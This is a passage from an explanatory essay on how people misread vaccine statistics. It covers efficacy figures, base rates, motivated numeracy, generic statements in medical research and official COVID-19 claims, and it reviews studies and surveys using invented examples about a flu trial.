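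Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies (counts rather than percentages) mainly helped those who were already highly numerate. If this holds more widely, a health agency that switches from percentages to counts may do little for people who struggle with numbers.

Weber and colleagues studied the mistakes people make when given natural frequencies. Many participants converted the counts back into probabilities, so they needed the difficult formula that the counts were supposed to avoid. Weber and colleagues think this is a habit from school, because German statistics lessons and textbooks concentrate on probabilities. Some students might also feel that counting people isn't proper mathematics.

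They compare this to a 1942 experiment by Luchins, in which people measured out amounts of water using jars of different sizes. After several problems that required a complicated method, most people kept using it on problems with a much simpler solution. Many then failed a problem that only the simple method could solve. Sticking to a familiar method plausibly explains why German students struggle, but people who learned little about probability at school may fail for other reasons.

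Counts can't make up for missing information. Martin's "9 of 19 patients" is already a count of people, but it leaves out how many people in the town had the vaccine. Even with complete counts, he would need to notice which ones to compare.

### What people think "90% effective" means

People given the mammogram problem usually know that they have to calculate something, whereas a vaccine's efficacy looks like a calculation already done. Tentori, Passerini and colleagues (2021), in *The misunderstanding of vaccine efficacy*, tested what people think the figure means in three online experiments with 600 participants each.

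In the first experiment, 300 British residents explained in their own words what it means for a COVID-19 vaccine to be 90% effective. Only four gave a correct answer, which had to mention or imply a 90% reduction compared with unvaccinated people. According to Tentori and colleagues, 231 participants (77%) mistook efficacy for the share of vaccinated people who don't get the disease.

That figure probably overstates how many people were clearly wrong. It includes answers such as "It will work for 90% of the people that are vaccinated", which would fairly describe an all-or-none vaccine that fully protects 90% of people. Only 49 of the 231 answers explicitly said that 90% of vaccinated people, or of vaccinated people exposed to the virus, would stay well.

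The second experiment is better evidence because participants in Britain and Italy chose from precise definitions. Only 8% chose the correct one, fewer than we would expect if everyone had guessed. Nearly a third chose the percentage of vaccinated people who did not develop COVID-19, making it the most popular answer. Some options were long and complicated, so a few people may have chosen carelessly, but this one was popular even though it didn't mention unvaccinated people.

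Mistaking a vaccine's efficacy for the share of vaccinated people who stay well makes the vaccine look much worse than it is. In the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, the efficacy was 95%, and 99.96% of vaccinated participants did not develop COVID-19. Someone who makes this mistake will conclude that 5% of them fell ill, which is 125 times the actual figure of 0.04%.

We can work out the size of the error for any vaccine. Let *v* be the risk for vaccinated people and *u* the risk for unvaccinated people:

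efficacy = 1 − v/u

imagined risk = 1 − efficacy = v/u

The imagined risk for vaccinated people is their true risk, *v*, divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, *u*. In Leila's flu trial, 10% of the placebo group and 4% of the vaccinated group fell ill, which gives an efficacy of 60%. Someone who misreads that figure will think that 40% of vaccinated people caught flu, which is ten times too many. If only 1% of unvaccinated people had fallen ill, the imagined risk would be 100 times too high.

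Some people apply the figure only to those exposed to the virus, which is closer to the truth but usually still overstates the risk. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each group of Leila's trial were exposed to flu. In the placebo group, 10 of those 20 fell ill, and in the vaccinated group, 4 did. The risk for exposed vaccinated people was therefore 20%, not 40%. The misreading would be correct only if every exposed person in the placebo group had fallen ill.

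Professional explainers make the same mistake, and Tentori and colleagues give examples from Reuters and Vox. Participants with graduate degrees were no more likely than others to answer correctly. Of the 17 people in the first experiment who had taken part in a medical trial, 14 made the common error.

People have good reason to want to know what share of vaccinated people stay well. A vaccine with 60% efficacy lowers a 0.25% risk of illness to 0.1% and a 25% risk to 10%. A person deciding whether to take other precautions needs to know which of these applies, and can't work that out from efficacy alone.

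In their third experiment, Tentori and colleagues asked whether the misreading could put people off vaccination. Participants imagined a new variant of the virus that made 20% of unvaccinated people ill. Some read about a vaccine's efficacy, and others read what share of vaccinated people stayed well:

| Vaccinated people who fell ill | Efficacy | Vaccinated people who stayed well | Did the second figure make people keener? |
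|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 98% | No clear difference |
| 8% | 60% | 92% | Yes |

This fits the idea that some people think "60%" means 40% of vaccinated people would fall ill. But people may just be more impressed by 92% than by 60%, whatever they think the numbers mean. Officials who reported the share who stay well instead of efficacy could create a new misunderstanding, since 80% of people would have avoided this variant without any vaccine.

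People may not realise that they have misunderstood an efficacy figure. In *Trustworthiness of information sources on vaccines for COVID-19 prevention among Brazilians*, a survey of more than 172,000 people, about four-fifths said that published efficacy data were understandable or very understandable. The survey did not test their understanding, so we can't tell how many were right.

In the same survey, 71% of those who found the data very confusing were hesitant about vaccination, compared with 2.1% of those who found it very understandable. Confusion might make people hesitant, but people who already distrust a vaccine may also be more likely to call the data confusing.

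### When people think statistically without being asked

Martin can see that his uncle is a sample of one without calculating anything. People often recognise this sort of problem in everyday life. For example, when they hear that a student failed an exam that 75% of the class also failed, they blame the exam more than the student. Nisbett and colleagues use this example to show that people can take base rates into account, and they describe three conditions that make this more likely.

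The first condition is that people can see clearly what is being sampled. A die has six faces, and anybody can roll it again. In experiments by Piaget and Inhelder, children aged about seven to ten came to understand that a spinner might not land on one of its colours in ten spins, but was less likely to miss it in twenty. But it is hard to say what would count as another "spin" of the uncle's winter. It might be the same man in another year, or another man of the same age.

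People also need to see that chance plays a part. Football fans watch the ball take odd bounces, and students know they sometimes revise the right topic by luck. But Martin can't see the chance events that decided whether his uncle stood next to an infected person on a bus. One of the researchers admits to a similar mistake. He saw only two spells of drizzle during ten days in London, and for a long time afterwards he believed that people exaggerated how much it rains in England.

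Culture also affects whether people think statistically about a subject. Sports commentators talk about averages and lucky streaks, and people learn to think about sport that way. Nisbett and colleagues quote the saying that any team in the American football league can beat any other on a given Sunday, and note that it would sound odd to say the same about the kindness of churchgoers. If people mostly hear about medicine through patients' stories, they may never learn to think about treatments in terms of rates.

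Even when people think statistically, they need to judge how much the members of a group vary. Nisbett and colleagues asked 46 students to imagine exploring an unknown island. The students learned about one, three or twenty examples of something and estimated what percentage of the others would be the same. When they learned that one sample of a rare element, floridium, conducted electricity, their most common estimate was that 100% of floridium would. But students who learned about twenty obese men from one tribe were more cautious about concluding that the tribe's other men were obese.

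These answers are sensible, because samples of an element usually behave alike and people's weights differ. The experiment suggests another explanation for Martin's argument. If he thinks human bodies respond to a vaccine as uniformly as metal conducts electricity, one failure would be strong evidence that the vaccine doesn't work. His logic would be sound, but he would be mistaken about biology. Leila might do better to explain why people's immune systems respond differently than to lecture him about sample sizes.

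Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated Kahneman and Tversky's problem of the engineers and lawyers, but let people draw the descriptions at random themselves. Their answers then took much more account of the base rate than when the researchers only told them that the selection was random. Perhaps some of Kahneman and Tversky's participants had understood base rates but had not believed, or not noticed, that the descriptions were a random sample.

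### When people want a particular answer

In all these experiments, participants had little reason to care what the answer was. To find out what happens when they do care, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary experiment. For some of them, it was a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

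| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't. The correct method compares the proportions in the two rows. Of those who used the cream, 223 out of 298 (75%) got better. Of those who didn't use it, 107 out of 128 (84%) got better, so the cream seems to have done harm.

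Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One is to look only at the top row, where three times as many cream users got better as got worse. People who judge a remedy by its satisfied customers make this mistake. The other is to look only at the first column, where 223 is more than 107. This ignores the denominators, as Martin does with his hospital patients.

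Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream seemed to work. Most people got the skin-cream problem wrong, but those who scored highly on a test of numeracy did substantially better. The researchers' definition of numeracy includes both mathematical ability and a disposition to think carefully about numbers.

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. It showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and in cities that had not. Again, half of them saw a table in which the ban seemed to work, and half saw one in which it seemed to backfire.

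People now did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Liberal Democrats were more likely to interpret the table correctly when it showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when it showed the opposite. Kahan and colleagues found that this gap was larger among highly numerate participants, although it should have been smallest among them if the only problem were a lack of skill. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics than when the wrong answer did, compared with 25 points for less numerate participants.

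The idea of motivated numeracy is that a numerate person who dislikes the answer suggested by a shortcut keeps looking and finds the right method, while one who likes the answer stops there. Similarly, a customer who checks restaurant bills only when the total seems too high is being reasonable each time, but will tend to miss mistakes in his own favour.

Kahan and colleagues think people do this to stay on good terms with their own side. A person who is wrong about gun control suffers no harm from it, because one individual's opinion has almost no effect on the law, but may suffer a great deal for disagreeing with friends and coworkers.

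### Do numerate people really disagree more?

The 20-point difference between 45 and 25 points has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been quite small. The sample of 1,111 people was fairly large, but only about 280 of them saw each table, and the researchers then had to divide each group by politics and numeracy. It was therefore important to repeat the experiment.

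Ballarini and Sloman reported that they failed to replicate the effect while testing a way to reduce bias. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their experiment was similar enough to the original to be a convincing replication. That is a fair question about any failed replication, though the project is Kahan's own.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, ran a modified version of Kahan's experiment about immigration. Participants again interpreted figures better when the correct answer suited their outlook, but numerate people were not more polarised than others. In Sweden, Lind and colleagues (2018) asked about refugees and crime and found that people with greater numerical ability were less biased, the opposite of Kahan's result.

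These studies used different countries and topics, so their results could all be correct for the people tested. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) is a more direct challenge. Its researchers did not find that bias increased with numeracy, although they had published their plan in advance and used a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

It therefore seems likely that politics can affect how people read a table, but doubtful that numerate people are generally more affected. This matters for health education because, if Kahan and colleagues were right, teaching people to handle numbers could deepen disagreements about contested subjects. The later results give much less reason to worry about this, but they don't show that better numeracy would bring the two sides together.

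Gun control and immigration are also not medical treatments, and Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become symbols of group loyalty. They mention that Americans are not politically divided over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, so we shouldn't expect Democrats and Republicans to read a table about antibiotics differently. They do list one vaccine dispute, over whether vaccinating girls against HPV encourages unprotected sex.

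An experiment on a vaccine that has become a political symbol might produce results like those for gun control. But misreading a table about a vaccine, unlike one about gun control, could lead someone to fall ill or be harmed by a side effect. This gives people a reason to get the answer right, even if their friends would prefer another one. We can't tell from the gun-control experiment whether that reason is stronger than the wish to agree with friends.

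### Telling skill, format and motive apart

The evidence about format is the strongest because researchers can randomly assign people to see percentages or counts. If those who see counts do better, the format is the likely reason. Similarly, Kahan and colleagues kept the numbers the same and changed only the subject, so neither poor arithmetic nor an awkward format can explain why answers to the gun-control problem split along political lines.

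Researchers can't assign people to be numerate, and those who score well on a numeracy test may also be more patient or better educated. Any of these traits could explain why they did better with the skin cream problem. Experiments that train some people would be better evidence about the effect of skill. Nisbett and colleagues report that training in statistics makes people more likely to reason statistically about everyday problems and improves the quality of their answers.

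People who think "90% effective" means that 90% of vaccinated people stay well don't know that the figure compares their risk with that of unvaccinated people. They may be good at arithmetic and have no wish to find fault with the vaccine, so this misreading of efficacy doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. A sentence giving the risk in both groups would tell them what the figure means, whereas a course in probability might never mention it.

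One wrong answer from Martin about the flu vaccine wouldn't show why he made the mistake. Leila could give him the same figures several times, as percentages or as counts, and about either the vaccine or a skin cream. If he did well with counts and badly with percentages, whatever the subject, the format would be the likely problem. If he read the skin-cream tables correctly and misread only the tables that showed the vaccine working, she should suspect that he didn't want it to work. She would need more than one table of each kind, because he has a 50% chance of guessing the right answer to a question with two options.

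## How wording hides the numbers

Martin and Leila seldom have a table of figures in front of them. Much of what people hear about vaccines comes as generic statements without figures, such as "the flu vaccine works" or "vaccines prevent infection". Listeners have to guess the quantity, and experiments suggest that they often guess a much higher figure than the speaker's evidence supports.

### Ticks, ducks and right-handed people

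A generic doesn't always mean "most". People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although infected ticks are rare, and reject "humans are right-handed" although over 90% of humans are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another pair of examples. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, yet every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs.

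The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics, such as "ticks carry Lyme disease", express our most basic way of generalising, which children use before they master words like "all" and "most". On her account, this way of generalising depends on more than frequency. We generalise readily from a few cases if the property is dangerous, as carrying Lyme disease is, or characteristic of the kind, as laying eggs is for ducks. It also matters whether the exceptions simply lack the property or have a different one instead. A tick without Lyme disease simply lacks it, but a person who isn't right-handed is usually left-handed, and "humans are right-handed" seems to overlook such people.

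The linguist Ariel Cohen explains generics by frequencies instead. In his theory, a generic can be true in either of two ways. A randomly chosen member of the group may be more likely than not to have the property, or it may be more likely to have it than a member of comparable groups. Ticks fail the first test but pass the second, because other small creatures hardly ever carry Lyme disease. *Generics and Alternatives* turns the comparison into a matter of degree:

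assertability of "Gs are F" = P(F | G) − P(F | alternatives to G)

The difference between how common a trait is in a group and how common it is among other people has the same form as ΔP, the measure of whether a drug is connected with recovery. This difference explains why "Germans are right-handed", an example in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, seems false although most Germans are right-handed. Other people are right-handed about as often, so the difference is close to zero.

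But the difference for ticks is only about one percentage point, which hardly explains why that sentence seems so obviously true. Cohen also has trouble with "humans are right-handed", which easily passes his first test. He adds that the test must hold in every obvious subgroup. This rules out "bees are sterile", because queens are fertile, but it doesn't rule out the sentence about humans, because men, women, children and adults are all mostly right-handed.

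Leslie's appeal to danger has some experimental support, though less than the tick example suggests. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, showed 329 people pictures of invented island animals. Some animals had a harmless feature, such as dark blue wings, and others had a dangerous one, such as being highly aggressive. Participants rated whether one could assert a generic sentence about them. Danger raised the ratings only about as much as giving the feature to 3 or 4 more animals in every 100. When 12% or 20% of the animals had a dangerous feature, the average rating was still on the "unassertable" side of the scale.

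People may accept the sentence about ticks partly because they have heard it so often. In an experiment described in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, participants accepted familiar sentences of this type, such as "sharks attack people", 77% of the time.

### Weak evidence, strong impression

The psychologist Andrei Cimpian and colleagues (2010) compared the evidence people need before accepting a generic with what they conclude from hearing one. They used invented animals so that nobody had prior knowledge of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who learned that 50%, 30% or even 10% of a species had some property were often willing to accept the generic, especially if the property was dangerous or distinctive. But people who heard only the generic gave very high estimates of how many animals had the property, often 100%. *Generic Language for Social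 and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "Morseths have silver fur". People who hear only that sentence will therefore picture almost every morseth with silver fur.

The lower end of this gap is uncertain. Mirabile and colleagues note that acceptance was only weakly positive at low frequencies in the original study, and that a later study by Bian and Cimpian found smaller effects. But even if people accepted generics only when at least half the group had the property, the gap between 50% and nearly 100% would still be large.

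People's estimates are more realistic for familiar animals, but generics can still distort their judgement of a single case. In one experiment, people correctly judged that about as many ducks are female as lay eggs. But when told that Quacky is a duck, they agreed more readily that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female. Only female ducks lay eggs, so the first can't be more likely than the second. People seem to have relied on the generic "ducks lay eggs" as well as on their knowledge of ducks. Similarly, someone who believes that "vaccines prevent infection" may be too confident that their vaccinated uncle won't catch flu, even if they know the vaccine's efficacy.

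Memory makes this worse. Both adults and young children often remember a statement with a quantity as a generic, but they don't make the opposite mistake. If Leila says that vaccinated people caught flu 60% less often, Martin may remember only that she said the vaccine works.

Suppose a trial finds 60% fewer infections among vaccinated people, and a health official says "this vaccine prevents infection". She means that it tends to, which is a normal way to use a generic statement. A listener concludes that vaccinated people hardly ever get infected. When his vaccinated neighbour catches the disease, he says the official was wrong, and she replies that she never said the vaccine protected everyone. He is attacking a universal claim she didn't make, but he is doing so in good faith, since people commonly interpret generic statements as covering nearly every case.

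The official is partly to blame if she knows how people will take her words. The strong interpretation may persuade more people to get the vaccine, and she can retreat to the weak one whenever somebody points out an exception.

Critics can exploit the same ambiguity. "This vaccine causes blood clots" is true of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, though the CDC confirmed only about three cases of the clotting disorder per million doses. A listener who treats this sentence like the one about morseths will imagine a far higher risk. When people object, the critic can reply that the sentence is true. The experiments were about animals, so they didn't measure how much listeners would overestimate a vaccine's risk. But in Mishra and Dexter's survey, most people with neutral or negative views of the vaccines took "a small number of reports" of clots to mean 100 or more.

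How many cases a generic has to cover may also depend on the question it answers. The philosopher Rachel Sterken gives the example "cats are black". This seems to require that all cats be black if parents say it while teaching a child what cats are, but it requires only that some are if a pupil says it when a teacher asks what colours cats come in. Similarly, "vaccines prevent infection" is a reasonable answer to "what are vaccines for?", but it sounds like a guarantee if the question is "can I safely visit my grandmother, who is having chemotherapy?"

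A generic statement about vaccinated people also leaves out the comparison with unvaccinated people. In Leila's trial, 96 of every 100 vaccinated people didn't catch flu, but neither did 90 of every 100 unvaccinated people. So "vaccinated people don't catch flu" and "unvaccinated people don't catch flu" each fit most of the people they describe, and readers can't learn from either that the vaccine prevented 60% of cases.

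### How researchers word their conclusions

Officials and journalists may take their wording from research papers. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, reviewed 533 studies that four leading medical journals published between January 2022 and May 2023. They counted the articles that used at least one generic to report their findings:

| Journal | Articles | With generics |
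|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* | 141 | 108 (77%) |
| *BMJ* | 54 | 37 (69%) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 228 | 88 (39%) |
| *JAMA* | 110 | 13 (12%) |
| All four | 533 | 246 (46%) |

Editorial rules might explain some of the differences. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid overgeneralisation, while the *Lancet* asks them for a "general interpretation" of their results. The review found no sign that articles with generics had larger samples or covered more countries, as might be expected if researchers saved broad statements for their best evidence. Short summaries written for practising doctors were no more precise, as 48% contained generics.

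These figures may overstate the problem. An article counted if it contained a single generic, even if it gave exact rates everywhere else. The count also included cautious sentences such as "the study suggests that people with X benefit from Y".

The review also found that 52.5% of articles drew conclusions that went beyond the countries studied. One example is the statement that a vaccine against enterovirus 71, which can cause hand, foot and mouth disease, is "safe, well-tolerated, and highly effective" in children aged 2 to 71 months, with no country mentioned. Nationality can matter, since the clot-preventing drug clopidogrel works less well in Pacific Islanders, but for many treatments it may make little difference. A parent would probably be more interested in how many cases the vaccine prevented and how often it did harm, which the statement also omits.

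In *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, the philosopher Olivier Lemeire defends scientists' use of generics. He argues that a generic picks out a property that makes a category useful to a particular field, and that what else it implies depends on how that field works. His example is the title of a psychology paper, "Americans overestimate social class mobility". The researchers had compared Americans' average estimate with the true figure. Their colleagues would understand that the title was about an average, and wouldn't take it to mean that any given American probably overestimates.

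The difference matters in medicine too. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 20 points in three patients out of ten and raises it by 2 points in the other seven. The average change is:

(3 × −20 + 7 × 2) / 10 = −4.6

"The drug lowers blood pressure" fairly summarizes that average for other researchers. A patient who reads it will expect his own blood pressure to fall, but it would rise in seven out of ten patients.

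Lemeire also thinks being unspecific is sometimes useful. Researchers may agree that a vaccine prevents a disease before they know how well it works in people over 80, and a generic lets them state what they agree on. But he accepts that novices are likely to misunderstand generics because they don't know the field, and that even experts sometimes may. His defence is therefore much stronger for generics in a specialist journal than for those at a press conference.

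### Do laypeople and experts read the same sentence differently?

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees. Everyone read 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, including the one about the enterovirus vaccine. Each conclusion had three versions, and chance decided which one a participant saw:

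- Generic: "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events."
- Past tense: the same sentence with "reduced".
- Hedged: a version with "might" or "the study suggests that".

Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. Both scales had five points. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for generics:

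| Wording | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 |

Conclusions written in the past tense seemed narrower and very slightly more credible, so researchers who fear that careful wording will reduce their credibility may be worrying too much. Hedging, however, did reduce credibility a little.

Across the three wordings, psychologists rated the conclusions 0.32 points less broadly applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points less. Both groups also rated them a little over 0.2 points less credible. Experts in other fields didn't clearly differ from laypeople, which suggests that knowing the field matters more than having an advanced degree, but each of those groups had fewer than 33 people. The chatbots ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the conclusions as broader and more credible than laypeople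 did.

Changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied by 0.49 points more than it lowered laypeople's. This increased the gap between the two groups, so generics were not its main source. A psychologist who writes "the treatment reduced anxiety" may think she has limited the claim to her own study, while many of her readers barely notice the past tense.

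When asked which wording would best report a result, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the plain generic statement. Some disliked "might" because you don't need a study to say that something might be true. One person worried that "was an effective treatment" could mean the treatment had stopped working. None of the options gave a rate, so we can't tell whether adding one would have brought laypeople and experts closer together.

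### Two official claims from 2021

On 29 March 2021, the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, told the television interviewer Rachel Maddow that the agency's data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus, don't get sick". A CDC study published that day had followed 3,950 health workers and other front-line workers, who took weekly tests. Three fully vaccinated people had been infected, and the study estimated that full vaccination with the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine prevented 90% of infections.

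Walensky's statement was a generic. It was reasonable as a description of a tendency, but many listeners must have heard a universal claim, and the study published that day already contained exceptions to that. "Do not carry the virus" also implies that vaccinated people can't pass it on. The vaccines were bound to prevent some transmission by preventing infections, but the study had not measured how often vaccinated people who got infected would infect others. Within days, a CDC spokesman said that Walensky had spoken "broadly", that some fully vaccinated people could catch COVID-19, and that it wasn't clear whether they could spread it.

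President Biden went further at a televised town hall on 21 July 2021, when he said, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations." This is hard to defend as a statement about a tendency, because he was making a promise to each listener. He may not have meant it literally, since he also talked that evening about vaccinated people who catch the virus, but many people would have heard only the promise.

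By July 2021, there was already evidence that vaccinated people could catch COVID-19. Pfizer's main trial, published in December 2020, had found eight cases among vaccinated participants and 162 in the placebo group. The outbreak in Provincetown had also begun, and Israel published a low estimate of protection against infection that month.

Any vaccinated person who then caught COVID-19 was a counterexample to what President Biden said. If he had said instead that vaccinated people were much less likely to end up in hospital, the Israeli figures would have supported him.

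However, critics who quote these two remarks as typical of official advice are also relying on anecdotes. People remember the remarks because they were clearly wrong. In March 2021, the CDC still advised fully vaccinated people in its written guidance to wear masks in public, which would make little sense if the agency believed they couldn't carry the virus.

### "60%" or "between 50% and 70%"?

Officials may fear that admitting any uncertainty about a vaccine will make people lose confidence in it. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested this in November 2020, before the real efficacy figures were widely known. They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine on the news, and randomly assigned each person to one of two announcements.

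In the first, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective. In the second, the representative said it was "between 50% and 70% effective" and explained that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then imagined looking up the research a week later and finding that the most reliable study put the figure closer to 40%.

Before they read about this study, the two groups were about equally willing to be vaccinated and trusted the representative equally, so hearing the range instead of "60%" had not detectably reduced either. Afterwards, willingness and trust fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard "60%". The final difference in trust was about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the range would be the more trusting about 60% of the time. The final difference in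 willingness to be vaccinated was smaller and could have been due to chance.

These results are encouraging for officials who want to be candid, but the range may not fully explain them. The representative who said "60%" also promised that "we will be able to remove" restrictions, while the other said only "we may be able to". Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the range, the explanation and the more cautious language.

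The new figure of 40% was also outside the range. It was 20 points below "60%" but only 10 points below "50% to 70%", so people may simply have been reacting to the size of the mistake. A second trial could use a later figure of 52%, which would contradict the first announcement but not the second. It would also be more typical, since new evidence should usually fall inside a well-chosen range.

How officials express uncertainty probably matters too. In an earlier experiment by Han and colleagues (2018), adding the words "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be" to an announcement about a vaccine for an imaginary pandemic made people less willing to be vaccinated and less trusting. People who are told only "not sure" can imagine the worst, whereas a range at least tells them roughly how well the vaccine works.

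Both of Batteux's announcements described effectiveness as the chance that the vaccine "will work for you", which could encourage the misreading of efficacy that Tentori and colleagues found. An official could instead use the figures from Leila's flu trial and say that about 4 in every 100 vaccinated people fell ill, compared with 10 in every 100 unvaccinated people, and that both numbers might change. Nobody in the experiment heard an announcement like that, so we don't know how people would have reacted to the bad news after hearing it.

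## What real arguments and surveys show

In most experiments on these errors, researchers supply the figures and ask the questions. Ordak (2026), in *Statistical misreasoning in online content about vaccines*, examined arguments that people had made without any prompting. He collected 597 Polish-language Facebook posts from January 2023 to December 2025 that opposed vaccination or expressed doubts about it. To qualify, a post had to refer to numbers, risks or scientific evidence and give the poster's own interpretation, so he left out posts that only passed on somebody else's material. He then looked for ten kinds of error in each post. The examples here are adapted from his:

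| Error | Example | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring cause from correlation | "They fell ill soon after the jab, so the jab did it" | 70% |
| Base-rate neglect | "Most patients are vaccinated, so it doesn't work" | 58% |
| Denominator neglect | "200 complications last month is a huge number" | 50% |
| Cherry-picking | Citing one country where vaccinations and cases both rose | 49% |
| Small samples | "A few people I know had bad reactions" | 44% |
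| Intuition in place of probability | "They made it too fast for it to be safe" | 40% |
| Percentages without a base | "Side effects rose by 50%" | 32% |
| Confusing relative and absolute risk | "The risk doubled, so it must be large" | 27% |
| Reading a trend into random variation | "Cases rose this week, so it has failed" | 21% |
| Misreading a graph's scale | "Look how steeply deaths rose" | 13% |

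Every post contained at least one error, and the median post had four. But some of the categories overlap. "Most patients are vaccinated" could count as both base-rate neglect and denominator neglect, and the two errors about percentages seem nearly the same. A coder with fewer categories would have found fewer errors in the same posts. Longer posts also had room for more errors, and Ordak did not adjust for length.

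The most common set of three errors was inferring cause from correlation, base-rate neglect and denominator neglect, which appeared together in 139 posts. Ordak suggests that these three underlie more complicated mistakes, but each is so common that we would expect about 121 posts to contain all three even if they were unrelated. The two most strongly linked errors were denominator neglect and intuitive judgement. His figures imply that about 51% of posts with denominator neglect also relied on intuition, compared with 29% of the other posts.

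There was no category for the reversed conditional, so we can't tell how many posters mistook the share of patients who were vaccinated for a vaccinated person's risk.

### What the Polish posts can't show

Ordak did all the coding himself, and he knew that every post was critical of vaccines. He acknowledges that his expectations may have influenced his decisions. Some categories leave a lot to the coder's judgement. To accuse someone of cherry-picking, for example, we need to know what other evidence they had seen.

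He also chose the posts by hand, and several may have come from the same person. He reports that base-rate neglect appeared in significantly more than half of the posts, but a significance test can't make a hand-picked sample representative of vaccine critics in general. Many critics may not use numbers at all. Ordak summarises an earlier analysis of 334 British tweets opposing vaccination, most of which relied on personal accounts and appeals to values.

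The most important gap is that he didn't study any posts in favour of vaccination, so the 58% can't show that opponents of vaccines are especially prone to base-rate neglect. Supporters also write posts such as "I've had five doses and never caught it", which generalises from one person, or "the vaccine cut the risk by 95%, so everyone should have it", which leaves out how large the risk was. We don't know how often a coder would find errors in supporters' posts.

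Ordak suggests that fact-checkers and moderators could use automated tools to detect these statistical errors. A tool trained only on posts by vaccine critics might flag criticism of vaccines rather than bad statistics.

### Overestimating the danger of COVID-19

Surveys can provide some of the missing comparison because they ask people on both sides the same question. In December 2020, the polling company Gallup and the investment firm Franklin Templeton asked 5,000 American adults what percentage of people infected with the coronavirus needed hospital treatment. Brookings' *How misinformation is distorting COVID policies and behaviors* puts the correct answer between 1% and 5%. Only 18% of respondents chose a figure in that range, and 35% said at least half.

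Democrats, who were generally more worried about the virus, did worse. Among them, 41% answered half or more, compared with 28% of Republicans, and 10% were right, compared with 26%. By one estimate from CDC researchers, about 53 million Americans had caught the virus and 2.4 million had gone into hospital. If half of those infected had gone into hospital, there would have been more than 26 million patients, roughly 11 times as many.

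Republicans were more likely to underestimate the harm from COVID-19. In September 2020, 41% of them wrongly said that flu had killed more people that year than COVID-19, compared with 13% of Democrats.

Weak numeracy explains some of these errors. Among people who answered two numeracy questions correctly, 34% gave the right hospitalisation rate, nearly twice the overall share. But the gap between the parties remained large in this group. Unlike in Kahan's gun-control experiment, nobody had shown these respondents a table, so the gap may come from the news they followed rather than from how they interpreted figures.

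Gallup asked a similar pair of questions in August 2021, when vaccines were widely available. Rothwell (2021), in *US Adults' Estimates Of COVID Hospitalization Risk Depends On Party, Vaxx Status*, reports 3,158 adults' estimates of the percentage of unvaccinated people and the percentage of fully vaccinated people who had been hospitalized because of the coronavirus. The correct answer to both questions was less than 1%.

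| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about unvaccinated people | 2% | 16% |
| Correct about vaccinated people | 42% | 33% |
| Median effectiveness implied by the two answers | 88% | 50% |

Rothwell calculated the implied effectiveness from the relative risk. Someone who answered 50% for unvaccinated people and 6% for vaccinated people implied an effectiveness of 1 − 6/50, or 88%. That is close to the figure of about 95% that he cites from careful studies, although both answers are far too high. Many Democrats therefore estimated the relative benefit of vaccination well but greatly overestimated the absolute benefit. The person above would think that vaccination had kept 44 in every 100 people out of hospital, when the official counts suggested a difference of less than 1 in 100.

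The median effectiveness implied by Republicans' estimates was 73% among those who were vaccinated and zero among those who were not. Even among unvaccinated Democrats, it was 80%. People who think a vaccine does nothing have little reason to get it, but people who have decided against it may also look for reasons to think it does nothing.

These surveys may exaggerate how badly people misjudge risk. When the true answer is below 1%, almost every wrong answer will be an overestimate, and some people say "50%" when they have no idea. Brookings also suggests that some respondents may be showing support for their party rather than reporting a firm belief. In the August survey, others may have reversed the conditional and answered a question they had heard more often: what percentage of hospital patients were unvaccinated? That figure was very high in the United States at the time. But reversal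 can't be the whole explanation, since similar numbers of Democrats had answered "half or more" in December 2020, before vaccination was common.

### Mistakes by people reporting the survey

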